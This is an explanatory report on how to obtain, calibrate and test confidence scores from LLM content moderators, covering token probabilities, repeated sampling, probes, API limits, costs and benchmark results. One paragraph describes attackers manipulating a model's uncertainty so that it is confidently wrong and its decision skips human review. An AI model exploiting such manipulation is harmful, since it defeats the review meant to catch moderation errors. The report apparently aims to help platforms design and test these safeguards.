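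Trivia questions also have an agreed answer, which hard policy questions may lack. Liu and colleagues mention research on the problems with measuring calibration against disputed labels, but they don't discuss it further.

### When the score decides what happens next

Researchers first used uncertainty scores mainly as a diagnostic. The score appeared next to an answer or in a table of test results, and a person interpreted it. In newer work, the score determines what the system does next. In the simplest version, which Xia and colleagues use to introduce the subject, the system compares the score with a threshold and replaces an uncertain answer with "I do not know". Liu and colleagues describe a more elaborate version, in which a model that reasons in steps tracks the probability of each next token and returns to an earlier, more reliable step when uncertainty rises.

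The closest match to moderation comes from robotics. Shorinwa and colleagues describe KnowNo, a system in which an LLM lists a robot's possible next steps and gives each a probability. KnowNo then applies conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses cases with known answers to decide which options to keep, so that the right one is among them with a chosen probability. The robot acts if one option is left and asks a person if several are. A moderation system could do the same with "violation" and "no violation", sending the post to a reviewer when the method can't rule out either. The chosen probability holds on average over many cases that resemble those with known answers, so it doesn't guarantee the right decision on any particular post.

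A poor uncertainty score used as a diagnostic misleads whoever reads the test report. It does more damage when it controls the system, because the system then removes a harmless post or leaves a threat online, and no reviewer sees the mistake.

Liu and colleagues add that most methods measure doubt in a single output and don't follow it through a chain of steps. If one model transcribes a video, another translates the transcript and a third judges the translation, the third may give a high confidence score to its judgment of a sentence that nobody in the video said. That score covers only the final step, so the platform would also need to measure the doubt in the transcript and the translation.

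People also have a reason to attack a score that controls moderation. According to Shorinwa and colleagues, a model's token entropy rises when it receives prompts designed to make it break its rules, which could help a platform spot them. But they also cite work showing that attackers can manipulate the model's uncertainty directly. If a platform skips human review when the model is confident, a harasser would gain more from wording that makes the model confidently wrong than from wording that makes it uncertain, because the platform would send the uncertain case to a reviewer.

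## Getting a confidence score out of the model

To get a confidence score from an LLM moderator, software can read the probability the model gave to its answer, ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Engineers who run the model themselves can also look for signs of error in its internal calculations. These methods can give quite different scores for the same borderline post, such as "The rats are back on our street" without its photograph. This section uses invented model outputs for that post.

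### Label-token probability

An LLM calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary before it picks the next one. If the model must answer with a single digit, 1 for a violation and 0 for none, the probabilities of those two digits show how close the decision was. Some APIs return these probabilities as natural logarithms, called log probabilities.

Suppose the API returns −0.478 for "1" and −1.171 for "0". Converted back, these are probabilities of 0.62 and 0.31. The other 0.07 belongs to tokens that aren't valid labels, such as a "The" that would begin a sentence. Engineers can drop those and rescale the rest to add up to 1:

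$$p_y = \frac{e^{\ell_y}}{\sum_{k} e^{\ell_k}}$$

Here $\ell_y$ is the log probability of label *y*, and the sum covers only the valid labels. "Violation" now has a probability of 0.667 and "no violation" 0.333, so the moderator's decision is "violation", with a confidence score of 0.667.

Two other scores use the same numbers. The margin is the gap between the two most probable labels, here 0.333. Entropy measures how evenly the probability spreads over the labels:

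$$H = -\sum_{y} p_y \log_2 p_y$$

With two labels, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when one label has all the probability, to 1 bit, when each has half. The comment's entropy is 0.918 bits, close to the maximum.

For a yes/no decision, a platform gains nothing by computing all three scores. The margin is always 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the higher probability, and entropy falls as *p* rises, so all three rank posts in the same order. With more than two labels, the rankings can differ. Bachar and colleagues give their moderator four digits to choose from, because it has two ways of answering "inconclusive". If one post has probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and another has 0.5 for one label and a sixth for each of the others, the second is more certain by margin (0.333 against 0) but less certain by entropy (1.79 bits against 1). Such cases seem to matter little in practice, since the AUROCs of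 the three scores differed by less than one percentage point in each of the 16 combinations of model and dataset that Bachar and colleagues tested.

The wording of the labels can distort the confidence score. If the labels are "yes" and "no", the model may divide its probability between "yes", "Yes" and "yes" with a space in front, and software that reads only one of them will understate the confidence. Bachar and colleagues restrict answers to single digits so that they can extract probabilities the same way from every model. They also compute their scores twice, once from the five most probable tokens of any kind and once from the valid labels alone. The comparison is useful because a lot of probability on invalid tokens may mean that the model is about to refuse or ask for more context.

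### Verbalized confidence

To get verbalized confidence, the platform adds a line to the prompt asking for a number from 0 to 100 along with the label. For the comment about rats, the model might return "1" and "85", which gives a score of 0.85. This works with any model that returns text.

A platform can ask a model for its confidence in several ways. Bachar and colleagues request both a number and one of five bands from "very low" to "very high". Xia and colleagues describe prompts that ask for the confidence in a second message, for a confidence in each reasoning step, or for several candidate answers with a confidence each. In a yes/no decision, the last method means rating both labels. If the model gives "violation" 85 and "no violation" 40, the platform can rescale the scores to 0.68 and 0.32. This method at least makes the model evaluate the other answer, but the raw scores need not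 behave like probabilities, since these two total 125 rather than 100.

Verbalized confidence is unreliable because the model generates the number as text, so a stated "85" need not match the 0.667 probability it gave the label. Bachar and colleagues report that earlier studies consistently found stated confidence poorly calibrated and very sensitive to the prompt and the type of model. A small edit to the policy prompt could therefore move the scores of thousands of posts across the platform's review threshold, even if the decisions stayed the same.

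### Agreement among repeated answers

A platform can also send the same post to the model *M* times and use the share of runs that give the most common label:

$$A = \frac{1}{M}\,\max_{y}\,\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\,y_m = y\,]$$

The term in the sum is 1 when run *m* gives label *y* and 0 otherwise. If four of five runs label the comment a violation, its score is 0.8. The three methods give the same comment scores of 0.667, 0.85 and 0.8, so a platform that changes its method can't keep its old threshold.

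With five runs and two labels, the score can only be 3/5, 4/5 or 5/5. A platform could escalate the posts that score 3/5, or those that score 3/5 or 4/5, but nothing in between. Twenty runs allow 11 values. More elaborate counts don't help. Xia and colleagues describe one that divides the number of different answers by the number of runs, which for five yes/no decisions can only be 1/5 or 2/5. Another also uses the share of the second most common answer, but with two labels that is one minus the share of the first.

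The score also depends on chance. Suppose the moderator answers without reasoning first and each run picks "violation" with a probability of two-thirds. Over five runs, the majority answer will score 5/5 about 14% of the time, 4/5 about 37% and 3/5 about 49%, even though the comment and the model stay the same. In about 21% of batches the majority will be "no violation", which reverses the decision. The platform would need 89 runs to estimate the two-thirds with a standard error of 5 percentage points, but it can get the exact value from the label-token probability in one run.

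Agreement also depends on temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. At temperature 1 the model picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and lower temperatures favour the most probable token more strongly. The odds of "violation" for the comment are 2 to 1 at temperature 1. At 0.1 they are 2¹⁰ (1,024) to 1, so five runs would agree more than 99% of the time and a borderline comment would look like an easy one. Xia and colleagues used temperature 1 for the answers they compared.

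Some methods also vary the input. Xia and colleagues describe systems that paraphrase the question, change the system message or insert meaningless characters such as extra tabs, then check whether the answer stays the same. In moderation, it is safer to vary the wording of the instructions than that of the post, because replacing "rats" with "pests" or "rodents" would change the evidence the model has to judge.

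A method that adds clarifications to the input suits the comment better. The system generates the possible readings, in this case that the photograph shows rodents or that it shows the new family, and has the model judge each. Suppose the probability of a violation is 0.05 under the first reading and 0.95 under the second. If the two are equally likely, the overall probability is 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit. Within each reading the entropy is only 0.29 bits. The difference of 0.71 bits is the mutual information between the reading and the label, so looking at the photograph would remove most of the doubt. Liu and colleagues list this method under input uncertainty. It only works if the system generates the right readings, and a model that hasn't learned that "rats" can refer to people won't generate the second one.

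### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy groups repeated answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as agreement. A second model puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. The probability of an answer *s* to a prompt *x* is the product of its token probabilities, and the probability of a cluster *c* is the sum over the answers in it:

$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x), \qquad P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

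Semantic entropy is the entropy over the clusters, which practical versions first rescale to add up to 1:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log_2 P(c \mid x)$$

If the only possible answers are "1" and "0", this measure is the entropy over the labels, which is 0.918 bits for the comment. Computing it takes one call and no second model. The discrete version counts runs instead. With five runs, it gives 0 bits when all five agree, 0.722 when four agree and 0.971 when three agree, so it ranks posts exactly as the agreement score does.

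Semantic entropy can still be useful for the explanation of a decision. Suppose five runs all label the comment a violation, but the stated reason is a comparison of people to animals in three runs and a threat to the neighbours in two. The label entropy is zero, while the entropy over reasons is 0.971 bits. Under the DSA a platform must tell the user why it removed a comment, so disagreement about the reasons could justify a review even if the removal seems safe. Here too, a platform can avoid the second model by having the moderator return the number of the rule it applied.

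### Probes on internal states

While it processes a post, an LLM turns the text into long lists of numbers at each layer of the network. A probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists, usually from just before the answer, and predicts whether the answer will be correct. In its simplest form it is a logistic regression:

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here *h* is the list of internal values, and engineers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* on posts where they already know whether the moderator was right. For the comment about rats, a probe might detect a pattern that often came before errors on slang, even if the label-token probability was high. The main reason to use a probe is that scores based on the model's answers fail when the model is confidently wrong.

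A probe needs full access to the model, which commercial APIs don't normally give, and labelled decisions that include enough mistakes to learn from. Internal values mean different things in different models, so engineers must train a new probe whenever they replace the moderation model. Liu and colleagues also list methods that retrain the language model itself to estimate confidence, which takes more work.

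INSIDE compares a model's internal states across repeated answers and needs no training, so its poor results in Xia and colleagues' tests are weak evidence about trained probes. They are also weak evidence about moderation, because moderation answers are fixed labels. When the model answers without reasoning first, all runs that give the same label to the same prompt produce the same internal values. For a given post, INSIDE's score then depends only on how many runs gave each label, which the platform could have counted directly.

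### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the label-token probability then measures something different. If *r* is a particular line of reasoning, the overall probability of a label is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r)$$

A single run shows only the last term, the probability of the label after one line of reasoning. Suppose that in two-thirds of runs the model reasons that "rats" means the family and then gives "violation" a probability of 0.99. In the other third it reasons that the comment is about rodents and gives "no violation" 0.99. Each run gives a confidence of 0.99, with an entropy of 0.08 bits. But averaged over all runs, the probability of "violation" is 0.66 and the entropy is 0.92 bits. A single run misses this uncertainty because the model chooses between the two lines of reasoning before it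 reaches the label.

High confidence after reasoning can be justified. If the model answers correctly 99% of the time after reasoning, 0.99 is the correct score. Reasoning inflates confidence only when it raises confidence more than it raises accuracy.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on whether step-by-step reasoning improves calibration. Bachar and colleagues tested each moderation prompt in two versions, one asking for a direct answer and one for step-by-step reasoning. They report that reasoning "inflated confidence and harmed calibration" and advise against it in this setting. However, they left the reasoning runs out of their results, so readers can't tell how large the effect was or which models it affected most. Several of the models they tested, such as GPT-4o, reason step by step only when prompted. Newer models trained to reason at length could behave differently.

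Xia and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Their maths problems required step-by-step answers, and scores that compared 20 such answers ranked errors very well. But those results don't cover calibration, and Xia and colleagues didn't test the same questions with reasoning turned off. They also warn that researchers have tested most uncertainty methods on short answers, and that the methods may not work well on long chains of reasoning.

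Other researchers try to get a confidence score from the model's reasoning. Liu and colleagues list CoT-UQ, which uses the model's probabilities to estimate confidence from a single reasoned answer. Bachar and colleagues computed similar measures, such as the average entropy of the reasoning tokens, but dropped them along with the rest of the reasoning runs.

The studies may conflict partly because they used different scores. In the example, the label-token probability is misleading in every run, while agreement among runs recovers the two-thirds. Reasoning could therefore damage the label-token probability, the score that takes the least compute, and still leave agreement useful. Neither study compared the two scores on the same moderation posts with reasoning on and off, so a platform that wants both reasoning and a confidence score would have to do so itself.

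### Which APIs return token probabilities

Developers using OpenAI's current API have to choose between reasoning and token probabilities. *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, tells them to remove requests for log probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra allow that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so the most capable model in the GPT-6 guide can't supply the cheapest confidence score. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol came out in November 2026, and their entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) doesn't mention log probabilities.

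The same rule covers temperature, so a platform that uses GPT-6 Astra can still count agreement among repeated answers but can't set how random those answers are. If OpenAI changed the default temperature, the scores could shift even if the policy and the posts stayed the same.

Even where the documentation allows log probabilities, requests for them can fail. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. All of them returned the probability of the chosen token. Requests for two or more alternatives worked on GPT-5.1 but caused server errors on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. In a later post, a user reported that GPT-5.4 now worked but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. Without the alternatives, a yes/no moderator could still use the raw 0.62 for the comment, but not the rescaled 0.667. With four labels,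 the platform could no longer calculate the margin or the entropy.

In the forum post *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another user describes wanting log probabilities as a confidence signal for classification labels, the same signal an LLM moderator needs. They arrived normally until the user switched on Structured Outputs, a feature that forces answers into a fixed format, and then the list came back empty. A platform could instead follow Bachar and colleagues, who describe the format in the prompt, check each answer against it, and retry up to three times if it doesn't fit. These forum reports concern older models, and OpenAI may have fixed the faults since, but a platform should test its exact combination of model, format and settings before relying on the score.

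OpenAI's Decisions API, which became generally available in October 2026, looks well suited to moderation. It returns typed answers from GPT-6 Luna, meaning that the developer fixes their form in advance, and OpenAI says it is ten times faster than its standard interface. OpenAI doesn't say in the changelog whether each answer comes with a probability. If it doesn't, a platform would have to give up some of that speed to get a confidence score.

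It is less clear whether developers can get log probabilities from Google's models. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin asked about them and was told that Gemini did not yet support them through its OpenAI-compatible interface. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, another user reports that Google's own library rejected requests for them with Gemini 2.0 Flash. But Bachar and colleagues obtained them from three Gemini models, including two versions of 2.0 Flash, so availability probably depends on which Google service a developer uses. Both threads appear to predate the current Gemini models.

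A platform that runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) doesn't depend on these decisions. It can read every token probability and train probes on the model's internal values. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is open-weight and comes in two sizes. But it reasons about the policy before it gives a label, so its label-token probability has the problem described above.

### Access, delay and cost

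GPT-6 Luna is one of the cheaper models that can still return token probabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI priced it at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. The table applies those prices to one million posts a day, with reasoning off. It assumes a 500-token policy, 100 tokens for the post and instructions, and a one-token label. A stated confidence adds ten tokens to the answer, a follow-up question adds 30 to the second prompt, and a written explanation takes 60 tokens.

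| Score | Access needed | Calls per post | Added delay | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-token probability, margin, entropy over labels | Token probabilities | 1 | None | $60.50 |
| Verbalized confidence in the same answer | Text | 1 | About ten more tokens | $65.50 |
| Verbalized confidence in a second message | Text | 2 | One more call | About $129 |
| Agreement among 5 answers | Text | 5 | Small if the calls run at once, otherwise four more calls | $302.50 |
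| Agreement among 20 answers | Text | 20 | As above, with 19 more calls | $1,210 |
| Semantic entropy over 5 written explanations | Text, a second model and, for the full version, token probabilities | 5, plus the comparisons | Time to write and compare the explanations | $452.50, plus the second model |
| Probe on internal states | The model's internal values | 1 | Almost none | No API price; the platform pays for its own hardware |

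Moderating the posts once costs $60.50. Using the label-token probability as a score adds no cost, while running the model five times to measure agreement adds $242. The total of $302.50 is about a fortieth of the $12,000 per million queries that Liu and colleagues estimated for sampling from the largest models. On GPT-6 Sol, at $2 and $10 per million tokens, five runs would cost $6,050. Cost is therefore a weaker objection to repeated answers than it was, at least for platforms that can use a small model.

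Caching would lower these costs further. OpenAI charges $0.01 per million tokens for input its servers have stored from an earlier request. If every call could read the policy from the cache, a single run would cost $15.50 and five would cost $77.50, before any charge for storing the text. Platforms that can wait for results may also use OpenAI's background processing, now in public beta, which takes 30% off token prices for a two-hour window and 40% for an eight-hour one. This would work for rechecking posts already online, but not for screening posts before they appear.

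Reasoning can more than triple the cost of a run. If each run produced 300 reasoning tokens at the output price, one run would cost $210.50 per million posts and five would cost $1,052.50. A platform could save most of that by running every post once with reasoning off, then running only the 5% with the lowest label-token probabilities five more times with reasoning on. The total would be about $113 a day. But posts that the model confidently misread in the first run would not be rechecked.

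## Testing the score on moderation data

Hu built the Safety-Flag benchmark to test moderators on labelled items. Hu separately measures error direction (whether the model leans towards false alarms or misses), calibration and error ranking.

The benchmark has about 1,400 items, 198 to 200 from each of seven existing safety benchmarks, and roughly half are harmful. They range from toxic statements about social groups to harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Hu tested the six general-purpose LLMs and four guard models, plus three reference models left out of the ranking. Each model chose (A) to flag an item or (B) to leave it, and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. Hu also recorded label-token probabilities where possible. As a check on the labels, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabelled 150 items and mostly agreed with the originals. They agreed least on items from the Aegis benchmark, so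 some of the apparent errors there may be disputed labels.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Errors, all items | Errors, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 | 0.038 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 0.037 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 0.051 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 0.035 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
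| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 0.048 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 0.118 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

### Error direction

Llama-3.1-8B flags 85% of harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B misses 54% of harmful ones. For example, Llama flagged someone's description of how hard it was to come out to their parents, and OLMo passed a slur-free statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. The overall error rates, 46% for Llama and 32% for OLMo, don't show that the models fail in opposite ways.

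The direction also depends on the prompt. Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" with four models on three of the benchmarks, and the direction reversed in four of the 12 combinations. On a set of moral judgments, OLMo went from missing 80% of harmful items to missing 2%, while its false alarms rose from 3% to 73%. Rewording the instructions reversed the direction only once. A platform should run the test with the prompt it will use in production. It could also run every post with both letter orders and average the probabilities, though this would double the price.

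### Calibration

All six general-purpose models are overconfident. Their stated confidence is better calibrated than their label-token probability, which is surprising because earlier studies found stated confidence unreliable. For Qwen2.5-7B, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.086 for stated confidence and 0.195 for label-token probability. But label-token probability ranks errors better in all six models, so an engineer who chose between the two by ECE would pick the worse score for deciding what to escalate.

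A single ECE for all seven benchmarks can also hide large differences between them. OLMo's overall ECE is 0.127, but it is 0.446 on one benchmark and 0.039 on another. Pooling can make a model look better calibrated than it is when overconfidence on one kind of content cancels underconfidence on another.

Hu therefore also reports class-conditional ECE, the same calculation done separately for harmful and harmless items. Llama's is 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones, while OLMo's is 0.310 and 0.063.

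Even a perfectly calibrated model can have a high class-conditional ECE. Suppose a model labels 100 posts "violation" with a confidence of 0.8, and 80 of them are violations. Its ECE is zero. But it is right on all 80 violations, so its confidence and accuracy differ by 0.2 there, and wrong on all 20 harmless posts, where they differ by 0.8. Llama's 0.730 on harmless items therefore largely reflects its 85% false-alarm rate. Class-conditional ECE is useful for detecting one-sided errors that the pooled figure hides, but a platform shouldn't expect to reduce it to zero.

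### Temperature scaling

The standard remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the log probability of each label by a constant *T* before converting back to probabilities:

$$p_y(T) = \frac{e^{\ell_y/T}}{\sum_k e^{\ell_k/T}}$$

The calculation is the same as for a model's temperature setting, but engineers apply it to the recorded probabilities after the model has answered, so it affects only the score. They choose the *T* that gives the highest overall probability to the correct labels of a set of test items. This criterion penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so an overconfident model gets a *T* above 1.

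For a yes/no decision, temperature scaling raises the odds to the power 1/*T*. At Gemma's best temperature, about 6.2, a raw score of 0.99 (odds of 99 to 1) becomes 0.68. If Gemma had produced the 0.667 for "The rats are back on our street", its score would fall to 0.53. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5, so no item changes from "violation" to "no violation". Every score changes by the same rule, so the items also stay in the same order.

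This is why temperature scaling cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 in Hu's tests without changing any decisions or how the items ranked by confidence. Gemma's ECE fell from 0.169 to 0.037 on items not used to choose *T*, but the model still flags 27% of harmless content. If a platform reviews the least confident fifth of Gemma's decisions, its reviewers see the same items with or without scaling.

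The platform has to change its threshold after scaling. Gemma's scaled probability reaches 0.90 only if its raw probability was about 0.999999, so a platform that kept an old threshold of 0.90 would send nearly everything to reviewers.

Hu tested under favourable conditions, choosing each temperature on one half of a pool of items and testing it on the other. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test by fitting a temperature for each of nine guard models on one small benchmark, XSTest, and applying it to other benchmarks. The first Llama Guard's average ECE on user prompts fell only from 0.285 to 0.263, and MD-Judge's on chatbot responses rose from 0.114 to 0.145. They then fitted new temperatures for three Llama Guard models on 100 items from the same source as one of the test sets. On that set, the new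 temperature lowered the first Llama Guard's ECE from 0.286 to 0.199, while the XSTest temperature lowered it only to 0.260. A platform is therefore better off fitting a temperature on a few hundred of its own labelled posts than using one from a public benchmark.

Liu, Huang and colleagues also tested contextual calibration, which needs no labelled posts. Engineers give the guard model a blank input, treat the resulting probabilities as its bias, and correct every other output by the same proportion. Unlike temperature scaling, this can change the model's decisions. It slightly improved calibration for five of the six guards tested on user prompts, but WildGuard's average ECE rose from 0.144 to 0.241. WildGuard assigns a blank input a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies its odds of "unsafe" by about 200.

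Reducing Llama's false alarms requires a different model or prompt. One of Hu's reference models, which its developers made by training Llama-3.1-8B on a reasoning model's output, falsely flags 16.5% of harmless items, compared with Llama's 85%, and has an ECE of 0.109, compared with Llama's 0.368. This model reasons before it answers, so the result is some evidence against the view that reasoning always damages the label-token probability. However, much of the drop in ECE probably comes from higher accuracy, and Hu ran this model only once.

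### Error ranking

In Hu's tests, Gemma's selective risk fell from 0.173 at full coverage to 0.084 at half coverage. The half that would go to reviewers contains about three-quarters of its errors, compared with 50% for a random half. For OLMo, the share is only 62%, and a quarter of its most confident decisions are still wrong.

Few platforms could review half of the posts their LLM classifies. At 80% coverage, Gemma still gets 12.6% of its decisions wrong. Its score is clearly informative, but on this material it couldn't keep automated decisions within a 1% error limit with any realistic number of reviewers.

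*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), which compares the models Jev and Laya, gives further evidence that calibration and ranking need separate tests. Jev's high-confidence decisions were consistently more accurate than its decisions overall. Laya had a competitive Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and outcome) on one hate-speech test, but its confidence poorly separated right decisions from wrong ones, and few decisions qualified as high-confidence.

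### Guard models

On the items that Hu also gave to the four guards, the general-purpose models falsely flag 33% of harmless content on average. Llama Guard 3 falsely flags 4.8% but misses 34.5% of harmful items, and ShieldGemma falsely flags 3.8% but misses 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses are on content outside that policy. WildGuard has the best balance, falsely flagging 13.1% of harmless items and missing 10.9% of harmful ones, although its training data overlaps with one of the benchmarks. The guards are also better calibrated on average, with ECEs from 0.076 to 0.178, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models.

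Liu, Huang and colleagues found larger problems when they tested their nine guards on 12 benchmarks. Several guards gave most of their predictions a confidence above 0.9, whether or not the predictions were right. The lowest average ECE was 0.144 for judging user prompts (WildGuard) and 0.114 for judging chatbot responses (MD-Judge). On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, WildGuard had a high F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 0.349.

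Their averages for user prompts cover seven benchmarks, two of which, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain only harmful prompts. A guard that misses many violations gets a very high ECE on those two, however well calibrated it is on mixed content, so the averages partly measure missed violations. The first Llama Guard, for example, has an ECE of 0.681 on HarmBench. Without those two benchmarks, WildGuard's average rises from 0.144 to 0.181, and Aegis-Guard-Permissive becomes the best calibrated at 0.155. All the guards still have a large calibration error, but which one is best calibrated depends on the mix of test items.

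Liu, Huang and colleagues also found a reason a guard's confidence can be misleading. They had three Llama Guard models judge blank chatbot responses. The guards gave the blank a 62–63% chance of being safe after a harmless prompt but only 16–29% after a harmful one, so they were partly judging the prompt instead of the response. On a platform, a similar fault could make a moderator confident that a reply is abusive because the post above it is abusive.

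Newer guards may still have this problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counts overconfident errors, which are test items a guard gets wrong with confidence above 90%. Qwen3Guard is among the best classifiers in the paper's tests but has a high ECE and many overconfident errors. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, has the lowest average ECE, at 0.0875. Counting overconfident errors alongside ECE is useful for a moderation platform because a confidence threshold would let these mistakes through without review.

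### Other languages, images and video

Safety-Flag is entirely in English. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a multilingual guard model, warns that a guard can have a strong F1 in English and still do much worse in other languages.

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured both accuracy and confidence in 25 decision models, which are LLMs that developers have fine-tuned to return a probability for each option of a fixed question. The models answered matched questions in English and 13 other languages, with content safety as one of seven subject areas. On average, accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points outside English, but confidence fell by only 1.8. The gap was wider for safety questions, where accuracy fell by 4.3 points and confidence by 1.3.

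As a result, a threshold set in English is too lenient in other languages. Du and colleagues chose thresholds that gave 95% accuracy on the English items each model accepted. In Tamil, the same thresholds gave 90.0%, so selective risk doubled from 5% to 10%, even though the models accepted fewer items.

Fitting a separate temperature for each language on 500 labelled items reduced ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%. Reusing the English temperature made the models underconfident instead. But the models were worse at ranking their errors in Tamil, which no temperature can fix. To get back to 95% accuracy in Tamil, a platform would have to cut coverage to 60%, from 85% in English. Tamil speakers' posts would then wait for a human reviewer far more often. If the platform kept the English threshold, it would make twice as many automated mistakes on those posts.

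If a platform uses an LLM to translate its English test set, the results could make its moderator look safer than it is. Du and colleagues tested models on the same reading questions in English and Tamil. The models scored 15.3 points lower in Tamil when a person had translated the text, but only 6.2 points lower when an LLM had, probably because the LLM's translations were closer to the English and easier for other models to follow.

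There is less evidence on images and video. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared multimodal LLMs with people who judge whether content is suitable to appear beside advertisements. The people had higher F1 scores in every category, but F1 doesn't show whether a confidence score could have identified the models' mistakes. Bachar and colleagues did test confidence scores on a dataset that includes images and video, as part of training a second model to predict errors.

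### When violations are rare

About half of Safety-Flag's items are harmful, but on a real platform the share is far smaller. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled 240,000 tweets from one day in September 2022 and had three people label each one. On average, 0.7% were hate speech, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

Suppose 1% of 100,000 posts break the rules, and the moderator has Qwen2.5-32B's error rates from Safety-Flag. It misses 8.7% of the 1,000 violations and correctly flags the other 913. It also wrongly flags 18.6% of the 99,000 harmless posts, or 18,414. Fewer than 5% of its flags are correct, compared with 83% on a test with equal numbers of violations and harmless posts. The table repeats the calculation for four other models that Hu tested.

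| Model | True flags per 100,000 posts | False flags per 100,000 posts | Flags that are right, balanced test | Flags that are right, 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 913 | 18,414 | 83% | 4.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | 891 | 12,969 | 87% | 6.4% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 806 | 9,603 | 89% | 7.7% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 751 | 5,643 | 93% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 655 | 4,752 | 93% | 12.1% |

If every flag led to automatic removal, Qwen would remove about 20 harmless posts for each violation it caught. The platform would do better to leave everything up unless it considers missing a violation at least 20 times as bad as removing a harmless post.

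Prevalence can also reverse a comparison between two systems. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images, and an ensemble looked better than one of the other detectors. But the paper calculated that at 1% prevalence, only 13% of the ensemble's alerts would be right, compared with 57% of the other detector's. The ensemble's false-alarm rate was 9.4 times as high, which matters much more when few images are AI-generated.

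Confidence scores need the same correction. Let *p* be a calibrated probability of a violation from a balanced test, and *π* the prevalence on the platform. If nothing else changes, the corrected probability is

$$p' = \frac{\pi p}{\pi p + (1-\pi)(1-p)}$$

At 1% prevalence, a "violation" score of 0.90 becomes 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 0.08, so the most likely answer changes to "no violation", with a confidence of 0.92. A "no violation" score of 0.90 rises to 0.999. Correcting for prevalence can therefore change both the decision and the order of the items, which temperature scaling can't do. A flag would need a score of 0.9989 on the balanced test to have a 90% chance of being right at this prevalence.

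*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) derives the general limit in a study of tools that predict violent re-arrest. For half of a tool's flags to be right at 1% prevalence, the tool must be at least 99 times as likely to flag a true case as a non-case. Qwen's ratio is 4.9 (91.3% divided by 18.6%), and Llama Guard 3's is 13.6. These ratios are for the models' default cut-offs. A platform can raise them by acting only on the highest scores, but it will then miss more true cases.

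The right prevalence to use is the one among the posts that reach the LLM. Suppose a filter sends the LLM 95% of violations and 10% of harmless posts. If 1,000 of 100,000 posts are violations, the LLM receives 950 violations and 9,900 harmless posts, a prevalence of 8.8%, and a balanced-test score of 0.90 becomes about 0.46. Even 0.46 is too high if the harmless posts that get through are mainly those that look most like violations.

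### Benchmark items and ordinary posts

The correction assumes a platform's violations and harmless posts resemble those in the test, which is unlikely. XSTest's harmless prompts are written to sound dangerous, and Qwen2.5-32B flags 28% of them. On ToxiChat, a set of dialogues, it flags 6% of harmless items. Most everyday posts are even easier to classify, so the estimate of 18,414 false flags is probably too high. But for half of its flags to be correct at 1% prevalence, Qwen would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.9%, a twentieth of the rate Hu measured.

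Hate-speech detectors perform much worse on ordinary traffic than on test sets. Tonneau and colleagues measured them by average precision, which summarizes what share of flags are correct as a detector finds more of the violations. It averaged 87.2% on short sentences written to test specific skills, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on random tweets. Part of the drop occurs because violations are rarer in random tweets, which lowers average precision. Another cause is that offensive but permitted tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, and the detectors often confused the two. A balanced benchmark would miss this problem if too few of its harmless posts were offensive.

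A platform could get a better estimate from two samples of its own traffic. A random sample gives the prevalence of violations and a realistic set of harmless posts for measuring false alarms, but it will contain few violations. At a prevalence of 0.7%, Tonneau and colleagues' 240,000 labelled tweets would include only about 1,700 hateful ones. So the platform also needs a targeted sample of violations to estimate misses, which should include some that its existing filters failed to catch.

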